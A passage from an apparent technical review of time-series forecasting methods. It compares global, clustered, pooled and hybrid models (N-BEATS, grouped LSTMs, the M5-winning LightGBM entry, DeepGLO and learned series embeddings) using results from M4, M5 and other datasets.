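Oreshkin and colleagues set out to challenge the organisers' conclusion about hybrids. Their network, N-BEATS, has no smoothing formulas or per-series parameters. They trained it separately for each frequency, using the same design and weights for every series of that frequency.

N-BEATS is a chain of blocks, each a small feed-forward network. A block receives a window of past values and produces a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the window it can account for. The program subtracts the reconstruction from the window and passes the remainder to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of the partial forecasts. The generic version has 30 blocks and learns the shapes of the blocks' outputs freely. A second version restricts some blocks to smooth trends and others to repeating waves.

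The generic version had an OWA of 0.797 on the M4 test data and the restricted version 0.798. The two together did slightly better:

| Series | ES-RNN | N-BEATS, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.778 | 0.758 |
| Quarterly | 0.847 | 0.800 |
| Monthly | 0.836 | 0.819 |
| Weekly, daily and hourly | 0.920 | 0.840 |
| All | 0.821 | 0.795 |

The overall improvement is 3%, more than ES-RNN's lead over FFORMA. Averaging again contributed, as Oreshkin and colleagues took the median forecast of 180 networks for each version. The networks differed in their random starting weights, input window length and the error measure used in training. Even with 18 networks, the two versions scored 0.803 and 0.800, still better than ES-RNN.

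N-BEATS was not an M4 entry. The paper appeared in May 2019, ten months after the test values became public. Oreshkin and colleagues chose their settings on values held back from the known part of each series. But they also knew which kinds of method had succeeded and could check a design against the test values, which Smyl could not do. The same design also beat the best earlier results they listed on the M3 and tourism data, so a lucky fit to M4 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The M4 result supports the claim that a global network can reach this accuracy on M4, but it doesn't show that N-BEATS would have won in 2018.

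This is enough to reject the strongest interpretation of M4, that neural networks need a statistical component or per-series parameters to beat good statistical methods. It also casts doubt on comparisons with a single "plain" network, because a hybrid can look very good or rather ordinary depending on which global network it is compared with. When Oreshkin and colleagues removed both the subtraction between blocks and the summing of partial forecasts, the generic network's OWA rose from 0.803 to 1.030, worse than Naive2. Both networks had the same number of layers and no per-series parameters, yet the gap between them was almost three times ES-RNN's lead over Comb.

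Oreshkin and colleagues divided the M4 series into 31 groups by frequency and field. N-BEATS had a significantly lower sMAPE than ES-RNN in 18 of them, but on the 10,975 monthly microeconomic series, ES-RNN's was lower by 0.34 points, about ten times the standard error. The two models differ in their networks, input windows and averaging as well as in their per-series parameters, so the comparison cannot show whether N-BEATS would improve if each series had its own smoothing coefficients.

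## Training separate models on clusters of similar series

A forecaster can also adapt a global model without per-series parameters by sorting similar series into clusters and training one model on each cluster. With 1,000 series and ten clusters, each model trains on about 100 series and forecasts only those. The method works with any kind of global model and is still used to forecast electricity demand. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) and *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) both present one model per cluster as a compromise between global and local forecasting.

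### Clustering by features

Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl (2017) presented an early version of this approach in *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks*. They described each series by 18 numbers, including its mean, its variance, the strength of its trend and seasonality, and the correlation between successive values. They then used a clustering program called Snob to group the series by these numbers, and trained a separate LSTM network on each cluster.

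Snob also chooses the number of clusters, by finding the shortest message that describes the clusters and then the features of every series, given its cluster. An extra cluster lengthens the first part and shortens the second, so it is worth adding only if the whole message gets shorter.

Clustering helped most clearly on the NN5 competition data, which covers two years of daily withdrawals from 111 British cash machines. It lowered sMAPE from 23.4 to 21.6, a statistically significant difference, though exponential smoothing still did slightly better. The gain shrank to about 2% when the team repeated the forecasts from several starting dates.

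On the 72 monthly series of another competition, CIF2016, sMAPE fell only from 10.69 to 10.53 with clustering, and MASE rose from 0.83 to 0.89. Even the small improvement in sMAPE may have little to do with clustering. The single network received 7 past months as input, while a version that split the series only by forecast horizon received 15 for most of them. That version scored 10.61, so clustering by features lowered sMAPE by a further 0.08.

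### Random groups

Montero-Manso and Hyndman pointed out that splitting a collection of series into groups and training a model on each makes the forecasting system more complex, however the series are grouped. Ten linear models with 25 coefficients each have 250 coefficients in total, while a single global model has 25. If the global model is too simple for its data, the extra coefficients could help even if the groups are random.

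The worst-case guarantee for new data suggests that using a separate model for each group adds little risk of overfitting, provided the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 series and three candidate formulas, the allowance for overfitting is 0.007 with one formula for the whole collection, 0.012 with a separate choice for each of ten groups, and 0.105 with a separate choice for each series. A clustering program in effect chooses among an enormous number of possible groupings, which makes the guarantee useless.

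To test the idea, Montero-Manso and Hyndman randomly split M4's 48,000 monthly series into ten equal groups and fitted a linear model to each. Together, the ten models beat both a single linear model and the standard local methods. Random splits also helped on most of the other M-competition and tourism collections they tried. They meant this as a demonstration, not a recommendation to split series at random.

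It is surprising that such large groups should help, because random groups of 4,800 series are almost the same on average. For simple linear models like those of series A and B, random groups of n series give an average squared error of about

noise + (1 − 1/n) × Δ + (1/n) × h / T

As before, Δ is the error from ignoring differences between series, and h / T is the error from estimating separate coefficients from T observations. When n is 4,800, the error moves only 1/4,800 of the way from the pooled model's error to that of separate models. This assumes that every series has equal influence on the fit. In real data, a few extreme series can distort the shared coefficients. The gain might arise because, after a split, each of these series can distort only its own group's coefficients.

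Random groups have helped less in other tests. López-Oriona and colleagues, whose method clusters series by forecast accuracy, also tried random groups with linear models on ten collections from the M1, M3 and tourism competitions. The best random split never improved MASE by more than 0.001 over a single model.

With recurrent networks, the benefit depended on the data. Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, clustered days of traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, treating the readings from hundreds of sensors on one day as a single item. With seven groups, the squared error one step ahead fell by these amounts relative to a single global model:

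| Basis for grouping | Traffic speed | Lane occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| Forecast accuracy on held-back values | 18.1% | 16.6% |

Training separate models on two random groups of the occupancy data raised the error six steps ahead by 20%. A safeguard returns a group to the global model if the group's own model does worse on held-back values, but it checks only forecasts one step ahead, where the random groups did little harm.

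### The comparison on eight datasets

Godahewa and colleagues compared the main ways of localising a global model, using pooled regression, a feed-forward network and an LSTM network as base models. Smyl co-authored both this study and the earlier one on clustering. The data were monthly series from M3, M4 and CIF2016, quarterly tourism figures, monthly hospital patient counts, daily visits to Wikipedia pages, and monthly and half-hourly household electricity use in Australia.

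They formed groups in three ways:

- **By features.** K-means clustering places a chosen number of centres among the series' features, assigns each series to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its series, and repeats.
- **By distance.** Dynamic time warping compares the raw series, stretching or compressing the time axis to line them up. Two series with similar shapes can then count as close even if the peaks of one come later.
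- **At random.**

For each of these, they split the collection into two groups, then three, and so on up to seven. This takes 27 models and gives every series six forecasts, which they averaged. They also tested Smyl's ensemble of specialists with two to seven networks, using the best two to forecast each series.

Averaging usually lowers error by itself, so a gain from these methods might have nothing to do with localisation. As a control, Godahewa and colleagues trained five networks on all the series from different random starting values, or seeds, and averaged their forecasts. These are the mean sMAPE scores for the LSTM networks:

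| Dataset | One network | Five seeds | Specialists | Random groups | Feature groups | Distance groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 14.82 | 14.74 | 14.55 | 14.64 | 14.33 | 14.14 |
| M4 | 14.21 | 14.39 | 13.96 | 14.04 | 13.65 | 13.48 |
| CIF2016 | 11.47 | 10.98 | 10.55 | 10.81 | 10.77 | 11.10 |
| Electricity, half-hourly | 34.96 | 34.94 | 34.92 | 35.28 | 34.83 | 34.79 |
| Electricity, monthly | 26.76 | 26.72 | 25.56 | 25.69 | 25.23 | 25.64 |
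| Wikipedia | 46.52 | 46.42 | 46.63 | 47.03 | 46.88 | 46.99 |
| Tourism | 15.99 | 16.21 | 16.25 | 16.49 | 16.39 | 16.46 |
| Hospital | 19.80 | 19.76 | 19.50 | 19.41 | 19.30 | 19.40 |

On M4, training separate models on groups of series clustered by distance lowered the error by 5%. Averaging forecasts over seeds does not explain this improvement, since it raised the error from 14.21 to 14.39. An average of several forecasts is rarely less accurate than a typical individual forecast, so the single network that scored 14.21 was probably a lucky run. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 elsewhere in the table could also be due to chance.

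Random groups are a closer control for similarity because they use the same number of models and the same averaging. Feature groups beat them on all eight datasets, by 0.3% to 2.8%. Distance groups beat random groups on seven, but on four of those the gap was 0.05 points or less. Grouping similar series seems to help slightly.

Pooled regression gained more on M4:

| Pooled regression on M4 | sMAPE |
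|---|---|
| One model | 13.77 |
| Random groups | 13.73 |
| Specialists | 13.63 |
| Feature groups | 13.00 |
| Distance groups | 12.87 |

With pooled regression, random groups made almost no difference, so nearly all of the 6.5% gain from distance groups came from similarity. This test is also cleaner than the one with neural networks, because pooled regression has no settings such as network size to tune. Godahewa and colleagues chose the networks' settings on a random sample of series about as large as one small group, then used the same settings for the single network, which may have been too small for the full collection.

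FFORMA, which weights local forecasts, scored 12.64 on M4, better than any of the grouped models. N-BEATS, a global network that the team ran with default settings, scored 13.40, slightly better than the best localised LSTM.

### What a single grouping loses

If each series belongs to exactly one group, each model is trained only on the series in its own group. This matters most for series near a boundary. Suppose the coefficients φ of a collection are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a clustering program separates the series without error into those below 0.5 and those above. The lower group gets a shared coefficient of 0.25 and the upper group 0.75. Two series with nearly identical coefficients, 0.49 and 0.51, are then modeled with 0.25 and 0.75.

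With three groups, both series fall in the middle group and get a coefficient of 0.5. With four, they get 0.375 and 0.625. For linear models, averaging the forecasts is the same as averaging the coefficients, and the averages over the groupings with two to seven groups are 0.42 and 0.58. Both are much closer to the true values than with two groups, because each series shares a model with different neighbours in different groupings.

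On M4, repeating K-means with different numbers of groups lowered the LSTM's error from 13.90 to 13.65 and pooled regression's from 13.30 to 13.00. Changing only the random start of the clustering did not help the LSTM, whose error was 14.05, and left pooled regression's almost unchanged at 13.29. K-means probably found nearly the same groups each time, so averaging the results could add little.

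Choosing the number of groups well can achieve much of the same gain. X-means is a version of K-means that chooses the number of groups automatically. On M4, the LSTM with a single X-means grouping scored 13.65, the same as the average of six groupings. Of the other seven datasets, the average did better on five and X-means on two.

A single grouping can also make forecasts much worse. Pooled regression scored 23.12 on M4 with one run of K-means++, against 13.30 with ordinary K-means, though the two methods differ only in how they choose the starting centres. The 23.12 is either a misprint or the result of a model failing in one of the groups.

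Soft clustering would deal with cluster boundaries more directly. Each series would belong partly to several clusters, and its forecast would be a weighted average of the forecasts from those clusters' models. Ma and colleagues list assigning each series to a single cluster as a limitation of their work and suggest soft clustering as a next step.

### Where grouping did not help

On the tourism data, the single LSTM (15.99) beat every localised version, and exponential smoothing (15.07) beat all the LSTMs. Small groups don't obviously explain this, because every kind of grouping helped on CIF2016, which has only 72 series compared with tourism's 427. Localisation can also work on the tourism data, since pooled regression improved from 15.86 to 15.16 with feature groups and to 15.06 with specialists.

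On the hospital data, the choice of base model mattered far more than whether the series were grouped. Exponential smoothing scored 17.46 and beat every version of the LSTM and feed-forward networks, with or without groups. The best LSTM result was 19.30. Pooled regression scored 17.56 without groups and 17.43 with feature groups, so only the grouped version beat exponential smoothing, by a trivial margin.

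Godahewa and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain on Wikipedia to the similarity of the series. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their pooled regression, whose error fell from 131.9 to 91.5 with feature groups. The series must differ in ways that affect a linear model's accuracy. The LSTM, which scored about 46.5 without groups, could apparently handle those differences by itself.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman expect clustering to help less as global models improve. In their test on all of M4 as one collection, training a separate network for each frequency gave a one-step MASE of 0.763, no better than the 0.760 of a single network that received the frequency and other features as inputs. A single network can take any information that a clustering program uses as input. The network then learns how to use that information, and every series still contributes to the same weights.

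### Specialists compared with clusters

Specialists have the advantage of needing no features or distances. With LSTM networks, they beat the single network on six of the eight datasets. They had the best score of any method on CIF2016, but feature groups beat them on five datasets, including M3 and M4.

Godahewa and colleagues caution that they tested a generic version of the algorithm. They used the same procedure for every dataset and a different base model from Smyl's. Smyl's specialists in M4 had built-in exponential smoothing and settings chosen by an expert. The results are therefore a fair test of the algorithm as an add-on for ordinary global models, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed to the winning entry.

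They recommend repeated clustering rather than specialists, and report that twelve of their global models were significantly better than the local benchmarks. The significance claim is doubtful. The test they describe compares 47 methods using one average score for each of seven datasets, with M4 left out. With seven pairs of scores, the smallest p-value this test can produce is about 0.016, but their correction for more than 1,000 comparisons would require one below 0.00005.

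Computing time is a smaller concern. On the Wikipedia data, the single LSTM took 68 minutes, compared with 109 for repeated clustering and 114 for specialists. Pooled regression took less than half a minute with or without repeated clustering, but five minutes with specialists.

### Adding local forecasts

Godahewa and colleagues also averaged the LSTM's forecasts with those of two local models, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. The sMAPE scores on four of the datasets were:

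| Dataset | One LSTM | Distance groups | One LSTM + local models | Distance groups + local models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 14.82 | 14.14 | 13.54 | 13.45 |
| M4 | 14.21 | 13.48 | 12.73 | 12.57 |
| Tourism | 15.99 | 16.46 | 14.26 | 14.35 |
| Hospital | 19.80 | 19.40 | 17.36 | 17.32 |

On M4, averaging the forecasts of a single LSTM with those of the two local models lowered the error by 10%, twice as much as grouping series by distance did. With the local models included, grouping lowered the error by only another 1.3%, just enough to beat FFORMA. The local forecasts seem to provide much of the same adaptation as grouping.

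Part of the improvement must come from averaging three quite different methods, but Godahewa and colleagues give no score for the two local models averaged without the network. ARIMA alone had an error of 13.08 on M4, lower than any of the LSTM versions. Adding the two local models can also make forecasts worse, as it did on the Wikipedia data, where exponential smoothing had an error of 52.54 and the single LSTM's error rose from 46.52 to 48.07.

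## The M5 winner: averaging models trained by store, category and department

The winner of the M5 Accuracy competition in 2020 also trained separate models on groups of series, but took the groups from the retailer's own organisation instead of a clustering program. YeonJun In, an undergraduate in South Korea, trained models on single stores and on the product categories and departments within each store, then averaged six forecasts for every product. The entry's error was 22% lower than the best benchmark's.

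### Sales that add up

Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Each product has a separate series in each store, which makes 30,490 series. These add up to totals for each product, department, category, store and state, and for combinations such as one department in one store. Including the totals, there are 42,840 series at twelve levels (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants forecast 28 days of sales for only the 30,490 product-store series, and the organisers summed these forecasts to get the rest.

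Unlike M4 entrants, M5 entrants knew the dates and what each series measured. They also had weekly prices, a calendar of events such as the Super Bowl, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food assistance. Many of the bottom-level series consist largely of zeros because a product may go days without a sale, a pattern forecasters call intermittent demand.

The organisers scored each series with the root mean squared scaled error, a relative of MASE:

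RMSSE = √(average squared forecast error / average squared day-to-day change in known sales)

The M5 organizers squared the forecast errors because many of the daily sales figures were zero. Suppose a product sells seven units on one unpredictable day a week and none on the other six, an average of one unit a day. A forecast of 0 for every day has a lower mean absolute error (1.0) than a forecast of 1 (1.7), but a shop that relied on the forecast of 0 would stock nothing. With squared errors, the forecast of 1 is better, with a mean of 6 against 7.

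The overall score, WRMSSE, is a weighted average that counts each of the twelve levels equally and each series within a level in proportion to its recent dollar sales. The nine levels above individual products contain only 154 series but determine three quarters of the score, while the 30,490 series that entrants forecast directly determine one twelfth.

### The winning method

In and Jung (2022), in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling*, describe the entry. It has four steps:

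1. Divide the 30,490 series into pools in three ways: by store (10 pools), by store and category (30), and by store and department (70).
2. Train two models on each pool, one direct and one recursive, which makes 220 models.
3. Forecast each product in each store with the six models whose pools contain it.
4. Average the six forecasts with equal weights.

For a product from the smaller of the two hobbies departments, in one Californian store, the six models are:

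| Pool | Series in the pool | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the store | 3,049 | 1 direct, 1 recursive |
| Hobbies in the store | 565 | 1 direct, 1 recursive |
| The product's department in the store | 149 | 1 direct, 1 recursive |

The models are gradient-boosted decision trees, the same type that FFORMA used, but they forecast sales directly instead of choosing weights for other forecasts. One tree might check whether the day is a Saturday and then whether the price is below normal. To build the trees, In used LightGBM, a fast and popular program, with a loss designed for data with many zeros and a few large values. The inputs included past sales, prices, promotions, events, the calendar, and labels that identify the series. *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting*, by Wellens, Udenio and Boute, counts 660,000 trees in the whole entry.

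A recursive model forecasts one day's sales, then uses that forecast in place of actual sales to forecast the next day. Suppose the rule is half of the previous day's sales plus 5. After a day with 20 sales, the model forecasts 15, then 12.5, then 11.25. If actual sales on the first day are 19, the first forecast is 4 too low, and this error lowers the second forecast by 2 and the third by 1.

A direct model forecasts every day from values that are already known, so errors in one forecast don't carry over into the next, but its inputs are older. A single direct model that treats all 28 days alike can only use sales from at least 28 days before the day it forecasts. For the first day of the test, 23 May 2016, it would have to ignore the 27 most recent days of sales. YeonJun In found that the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, and therefore combined the two kinds.

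### Parameters for groups

The winning models are trees rather than neural networks, and they share their parameters across all the series in a store, category or department. The M5 result therefore supports training on subsets of a collection, but it gives little evidence about giving each series its own weights or smoothing coefficients. In and Jung call their approach partial pooling, but statisticians usually use that term for pulling separate estimates towards a group average.

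In a model for one store, however, a product's label picks out exactly one series, so a tree that splits on the label can adjust the forecast for that series alone. A test by Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* suggests that trees can come to depend on such labels. On products left out of training, the scaled error of their LightGBM models was up to 0.311 higher than when training included those products. Without the product label, the increase was at most 0.061. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not test In's models, so it is unknown how much the winning entry adapted to single products in this way.

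### Where the gain came from

The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks was local. A program chose an exponential smoothing model for each of the 30,490 series and summed the forecasts. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat it. These are its scores and the winner's at some of the levels:

| Level | Series | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
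| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Department in one store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product in all stores | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 4.5% |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3.4% |
| All twelve levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22.4% |

The three product levels contributed only about 6% of the total gain. For a single product in a single store, the winner ranked eleventh among the top 50 teams, and the best team beat exponential smoothing by only 4.4%.

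The same forecasts can improve the totals so much more than the individual products because independent errors partly cancel when they are summed, while shared errors do not. Suppose the forecasts for 100 products have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit, plus a shared error that makes them all 0.3 units too low. Removing the shared error reduces the typical error by 4% for one product and by 68% for the total. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, show with a formula that the squared error of a total includes a term for every pair of products whose errors move together. Models trained on individual series do not account for these terms.

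Most of the winner's advantage thus came from better forecasts of movements that many products share, such as weekly patterns, trends and the effects of events. Adapting better to each product would have improved accuracy mainly at the bottom levels, where there was little to gain.

### One model for all the stores

Ma and Fildes also trained single LightGBM models on all 30,490 series at once, using the winner's inputs. They tested a direct and a recursive version on five successive 28-day periods, the last of which was the M5 test period. They also quote scores from the fourth-placed team, which used direct models for each store and a separate model for each week of the forecast. The scores are WRMSSE:

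| Period | Direct, all series | Recursive, all series | Fourth-placed entry, by store |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 test period | 0.510 | 0.660 | 0.535 |
| One period earlier | 0.652 | 0.477 | 0.613 |
| Two earlier | 0.515 | 0.658 | 0.509 |
| Three earlier | 0.683 | 0.669 | 0.656 |
| Four earlier | 0.680 | 0.597 | 0.630 |

On the M5 test period, the single direct model beat the winner's 220 models, which scored 0.520. For individual products in individual stores, both single models (0.872 and 0.867) beat every team in the top 50. Ma and Fildes had the advantage of knowing which inputs had worked, but their result still shows that a forecaster could reach this accuracy without separate models for each store.

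However, the fourth-placed entry did better than the single direct model in the other four periods, by between 1% and 7%. Training by store may have helped, but so may using a separate model for each week, which allows forecasts for the nearer days to use more recent sales. Nobody changed only the grouping, so we can't tell from these scores how much it helped.

The M5 ranking depended heavily on the choice of month. The direct model was far better than the recursive one in the test period and far worse in the period before. Ma and Fildes call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery". Results were steadier at the bottom level, where both single models beat a local regression by 8% to 11% in all five periods. But the regression was a weak benchmark, because it did not use past sales and did worse than exponential smoothing in the test period.

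The popularity of grouping among the top teams is not strong evidence either. Wellens and colleagues say that 45 of the top 50 trained LightGBM models on groups of series, but the organisers obtained descriptions of only 17 of these entries. Many teams also learned from the same public notebook, which trained one recursive model per store. The winner, In, adapted it for his entry. If most of the leading teams started from this code, their use of store models is weaker evidence than 45 independent decisions would be.

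Wellens and colleagues later found that the store models had a lot in common. They trained a few recursive store models in full and used their trees as starting points for the other stores. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took roughly 25% less time.

### Other explanations for the win

Prices and events are one alternative explanation for the winner's gains over the exponential smoothing benchmark, which used neither. The organisers tested the value of such information with a benchmark that forecast total sales and then divided them among the products. Adding two inputs, one for events and one for food assistance days, lowered the error of exponential smoothing by 6% and that of ARIMA by 13%. For exponential smoothing, the error on total sales fell by 26%, but accuracy for products in single stores did not improve. The winner's gains followed a similar pattern.

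The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, relied even more on this kind of information. Anderer's LightGBM models used the calendar and prices but no past sales. They had a WRMSSE of 0.528 after Anderer adjusted their forecasts to match trends at higher levels. Among the top 50 entries, Anderer's was the most accurate for states and categories and nearly the least accurate for individual products.

Learning from related series is harder to credit by itself. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, had predicted before M5 that global and hybrid models would dominate local ones, and global models did. But the organisers also ran two simple machine-learning methods both ways:

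| Method | Fitted to each series | Trained across series |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| Random forest | 1.010 | 1.065 |

Training across series slightly improved the network but worsened the random forest, another method that combines many trees. All four versions did far worse than exponential smoothing. They used 14 days of past sales without prices or a calendar, so a global model evidently needs good inputs to benefit from the extra data.

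Averaging probably helped too. Since the direct and recursive models did well in different periods, using both reduced In's risk of picking the wrong one. An equal-weight average of five leading entries scored 0.510, 2% better than the winner, although the organisers chose those five after seeing the results. Averaging doesn't always help. The average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecasts, both fitted to the bottom-level series, scored 0.723, worse than exponential smoothing alone, which scored 0.671.

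### How the neural entries identified series

The best entry based entirely on neural networks came third, with a WRMSSE of 0.536. *Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting* (Jeon and Seong, 2022) describes this entry, which was built on DeepAR, a global recurrent network that forecasts a range of possible values. DeepAR normally trains with actual past sales as inputs, but has to use its own forecasts as inputs when it forecasts several days ahead. Jeon and Seong made training more like forecasting by feeding the network values sampled from its own forecasts.

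This entry averaged 43 networks saved during 12 training runs. The networks shared their weights across series, and their roughly 100 inputs included labels identifying each series. Among the top 50 entries, it had the lowest error in forecasting each product's total sales across all stores and within each state, so networks were at least competitive with trees on these product-level forecasts.

Other teams handled series identity differently. Anderer used N-BEATS to forecast the 24 series at the top five levels from past sales alone, without labels identifying each series. The team in 21st place combined LightGBM with networks, some trained on all series and others on one store. Unlike ES-RNN and FFORMA in M4, none of the five prize-winning M5 entries contained a statistical model fitted to each series.

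### Local and global models for intermittent demand

Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, returned to the M5 data in a more direct comparison of local and global models. They used only series with at least one zero, from five collections:

| Collection | Series | Known values per series |
|---|---|---|
| M5, daily store sales | 30,490 | 1,941 |
| UCI, daily online sales | 1,191 | 76 |
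| Auto, monthly vehicle sales | 3,000 | 18 |
| Carparts, monthly sales of car parts | 2,493 | 45 |
| RAF, monthly demand for British air force spare parts | 5,000 | 72 |

They scored forecasts of the median and of four higher quantiles, up to the level that demand should exceed only 1% of the time. Shops and warehouses use such forecasts to decide how much spare stock to hold. The local methods included a Bayesian model and a version of exponential smoothing for intermittent demand.

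The most accurate model overall was TiDE, a fairly small feed-forward network trained on all the series in a collection. It beat the local methods on every measure on M5, and small global networks generally beat them elsewhere, especially between the 80% and 95% quantiles. The main exception was the spare parts data, where demand is rare and comes in large spikes. Using the quantiles of each series' own history as the forecast gave the best results on several measures for that data. Boosted trees were less accurate and their results varied widely between runs, but Damato and colleagues had adapted them to forecast whole distributions, a different task from M5's.

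The comparison removes one of the doubts about M5, because neither the local models nor the small networks used prices or events. The role of per-series parameters is less clear. The larger networks learned a vector of three numbers for each series, but the paper is inconsistent about whether TiDE did. DLinear, an even simpler global model, had no such vectors. On M5, its average score was within about 0.01 of TiDE's, and it also beat the local models at every quantile.

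## Learned vectors and local networks for each series

Each per-series parameter in ES-RNN has a fixed purpose, such as setting how quickly the level moves. Other hybrids give every series a list of numbers with no preset purpose, and training finds the values that lower the forecast error. This suits collections for which nobody knows a good formula, but the numbers can fit many more patterns than a smoothing coefficient can, including noise.

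### Basis series and loadings in DeepGLO

Sen, Yu and Dhillon (2019), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, built an early hybrid of this kind, DeepGLO. It treats each series as a mixture of a few patterns that run through the whole collection:

series i at time t ≈ F(i,1) × X(1,t) + F(i,2) × X(2,t) + … + F(i,k) × X(k,t)

Each X is a basis series shared by the whole collection. The multipliers F(i,1) to F(i,k), called loadings, are specific to series i. This method is called matrix factorisation because it approximates the data table Y by the product of two smaller tables, F and X.

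Suppose one basis series follows morning electricity use and another follows evening use, and their forecasts for the next hour are 2 and 5. A house with loadings of 3 and 1 gets a forecast of 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11, and one with loadings of 0.5 and 4 gets 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 21.

A forecast therefore needs future values of the basis series. A network, T, predicts these from each basis series' own past, and training minimises

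average of (Y − FX)² + λ × average of (X − T(past X))²

The first term makes the mixtures reproduce the data, and the second makes the basis series predictable, because even a pattern that fits the past perfectly is useless for forecasting if the network can't extend it. The program alternates between adjusting F and X with the network fixed and training the network on the current X.

A final network then takes the result as an extra input, along with the series' own recent values and the calendar. Sen and colleagues call this network "local" because it processes one series at a time, but every series uses the same weights, so only the loadings are per-series parameters. The model had 64 loadings for each of 370 houses in the electricity data. For Wikipedia, it had 256 for each of 115,084 articles, or 29 million in all.

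Sen and colleagues scored the forecasts by dividing the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the true values. They trained models both on raw data and on data with each series rescaled.

| Model | Electricity | Road traffic | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGLO, raw data | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.237 |
| Final network alone, raw data | 0.092 | 0.169 | 0.212 |
| Factorisation alone, raw data | 0.106 | 0.226 | 0.433 |
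| DeepAR, raw data | 0.994 | 0.211 | 0.993 |
| DeepAR, rescaled data | 0.086 | 0.140 | 0.429 |

DeepAR, the global recurrent network behind the third-placed M5 entry, failed on two of the raw datasets. With rescaling, it came close to DeepGLO on the electricity dataset and beat it on the traffic dataset. DeepGLO's clearest advantage was therefore that it did not need rescaling.

Adding the factorisation to the final network lowered the error by 11% on electricity and 12% on traffic, but raised it by 12% on Wikipedia. Overfitting plausibly explains the increase, since each article had only 747 daily values to learn its 256 loadings from, while each house had almost 26,000 hourly values to learn 64. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loadings, because removing the factorisation also removes everything the final network could learn from the other series.

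### A vector for each series

A simpler design, and now a common one, is the series embedding. The network receives a short vector of numbers, e, together with the past values:

forecast for series i = f(past values of series i, e(i); θ)

All series share the weights θ, and each series i has its own vector e(i). Each vector starts with random numbers, and training adjusts it along with the shared weights whenever a batch includes a window from its series.

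It may seem odd that a few constant inputs can change how a network responds to the past. Take series A and B from the earlier example, where the right forecast is 0.9 times the latest value for A and 0.1 times for B. Suppose the vector has just one number, e, and the network calculates

forecast = 0.1 × y + 0.8 × max(0, y + e)

Many networks contain units like the one on the right, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Let e be 0 for A and −10 for B, and let the latest value be 2 in both. The forecast for A is 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8, which is 0.9 times 2. For B, the unit outputs zero and the forecast is 0.2. A mirror-image unit would do the same for negative values. The weights 0.1 and 0.8 are the same for both series, and e determines whether the unit contributes to the forecast.

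In a purely linear model, where the forecast is w × y + v × e, the vector can raise or lower all of a series' forecasts by a constant, but it cannot change the coefficient w, which is the same for A and B.

Learned vectors also add few parameters. For 1,000 series, vectors of 16 numbers add 16,000 local parameters, about as many per series as ES-RNN has for monthly data. Connecting them to a first layer of 64 units adds 1,024 shared weights. With a network of 34,000 weights, the total is about 51,000. Training a separate 34,000-weight network for each series would require 34 million weights.

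### Local effects in networks of sensors

In *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting*, Cini, Marisca and colleagues (2023) tested these options on data from connected sensors. A traffic jam at one road detector soon reaches the next, so knowing which detectors are neighbours can improve forecasts. A graph neural network combines each sensor's readings with those of its neighbours, using the same weights for every sensor. "Local effects" are the characteristics specific to one sensor.

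They compared several versions of one graph network on 207 detectors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The scores are mean absolute errors, and the parameter counts are for the Bay Area.

| Version | Los Angeles | Bay Area | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights shared | 3.35 | 1.72 | 47,100 |
| Separate output layer for each sensor | 3.09 | 1.58 | 300,000 |
| Separate input and output layers | 3.16 | 1.70 | 528,000 |
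| Vector for each sensor | 3.07 | 1.58 | 61,600 |
| Separate recurrent network for each sensor | 3.69 | 1.91 | 11,000,000 |

Vectors of 32 numbers did as well as separate output layers and needed only about a fifth as many parameters. Separate networks did worst, although they could adapt the most.

The main comparison added half-hourly electricity use at 485 Irish businesses and hourly pollution readings from 437 Chinese monitoring stations. It also included a plain recurrent network with no information about neighbours.

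| Dataset | Recurrent | Recurrent + vectors | Graph | Graph + vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles traffic | 3.54 | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.08 |
| Bay Area traffic | 1.77 | 1.59 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Irish electricity | 457 | 422 | 439 | 412 |
| Chinese air pollution | 14.02 | 13.73 | 12.74 | 12.33 |

On the first three datasets, giving the recurrent network a vector for each sensor helped more than giving it the neighbours' readings. The pollution dataset was the exception, perhaps because pollution drifts from one station to the next. The gains from adding vectors were smaller for models that already had some local parameters. When Cini and colleagues fed vectors directly to Graph WaveNet, a published design that uses vectors to infer which sensors are related, its forecasts improved on two datasets and got slightly worse on the other two.

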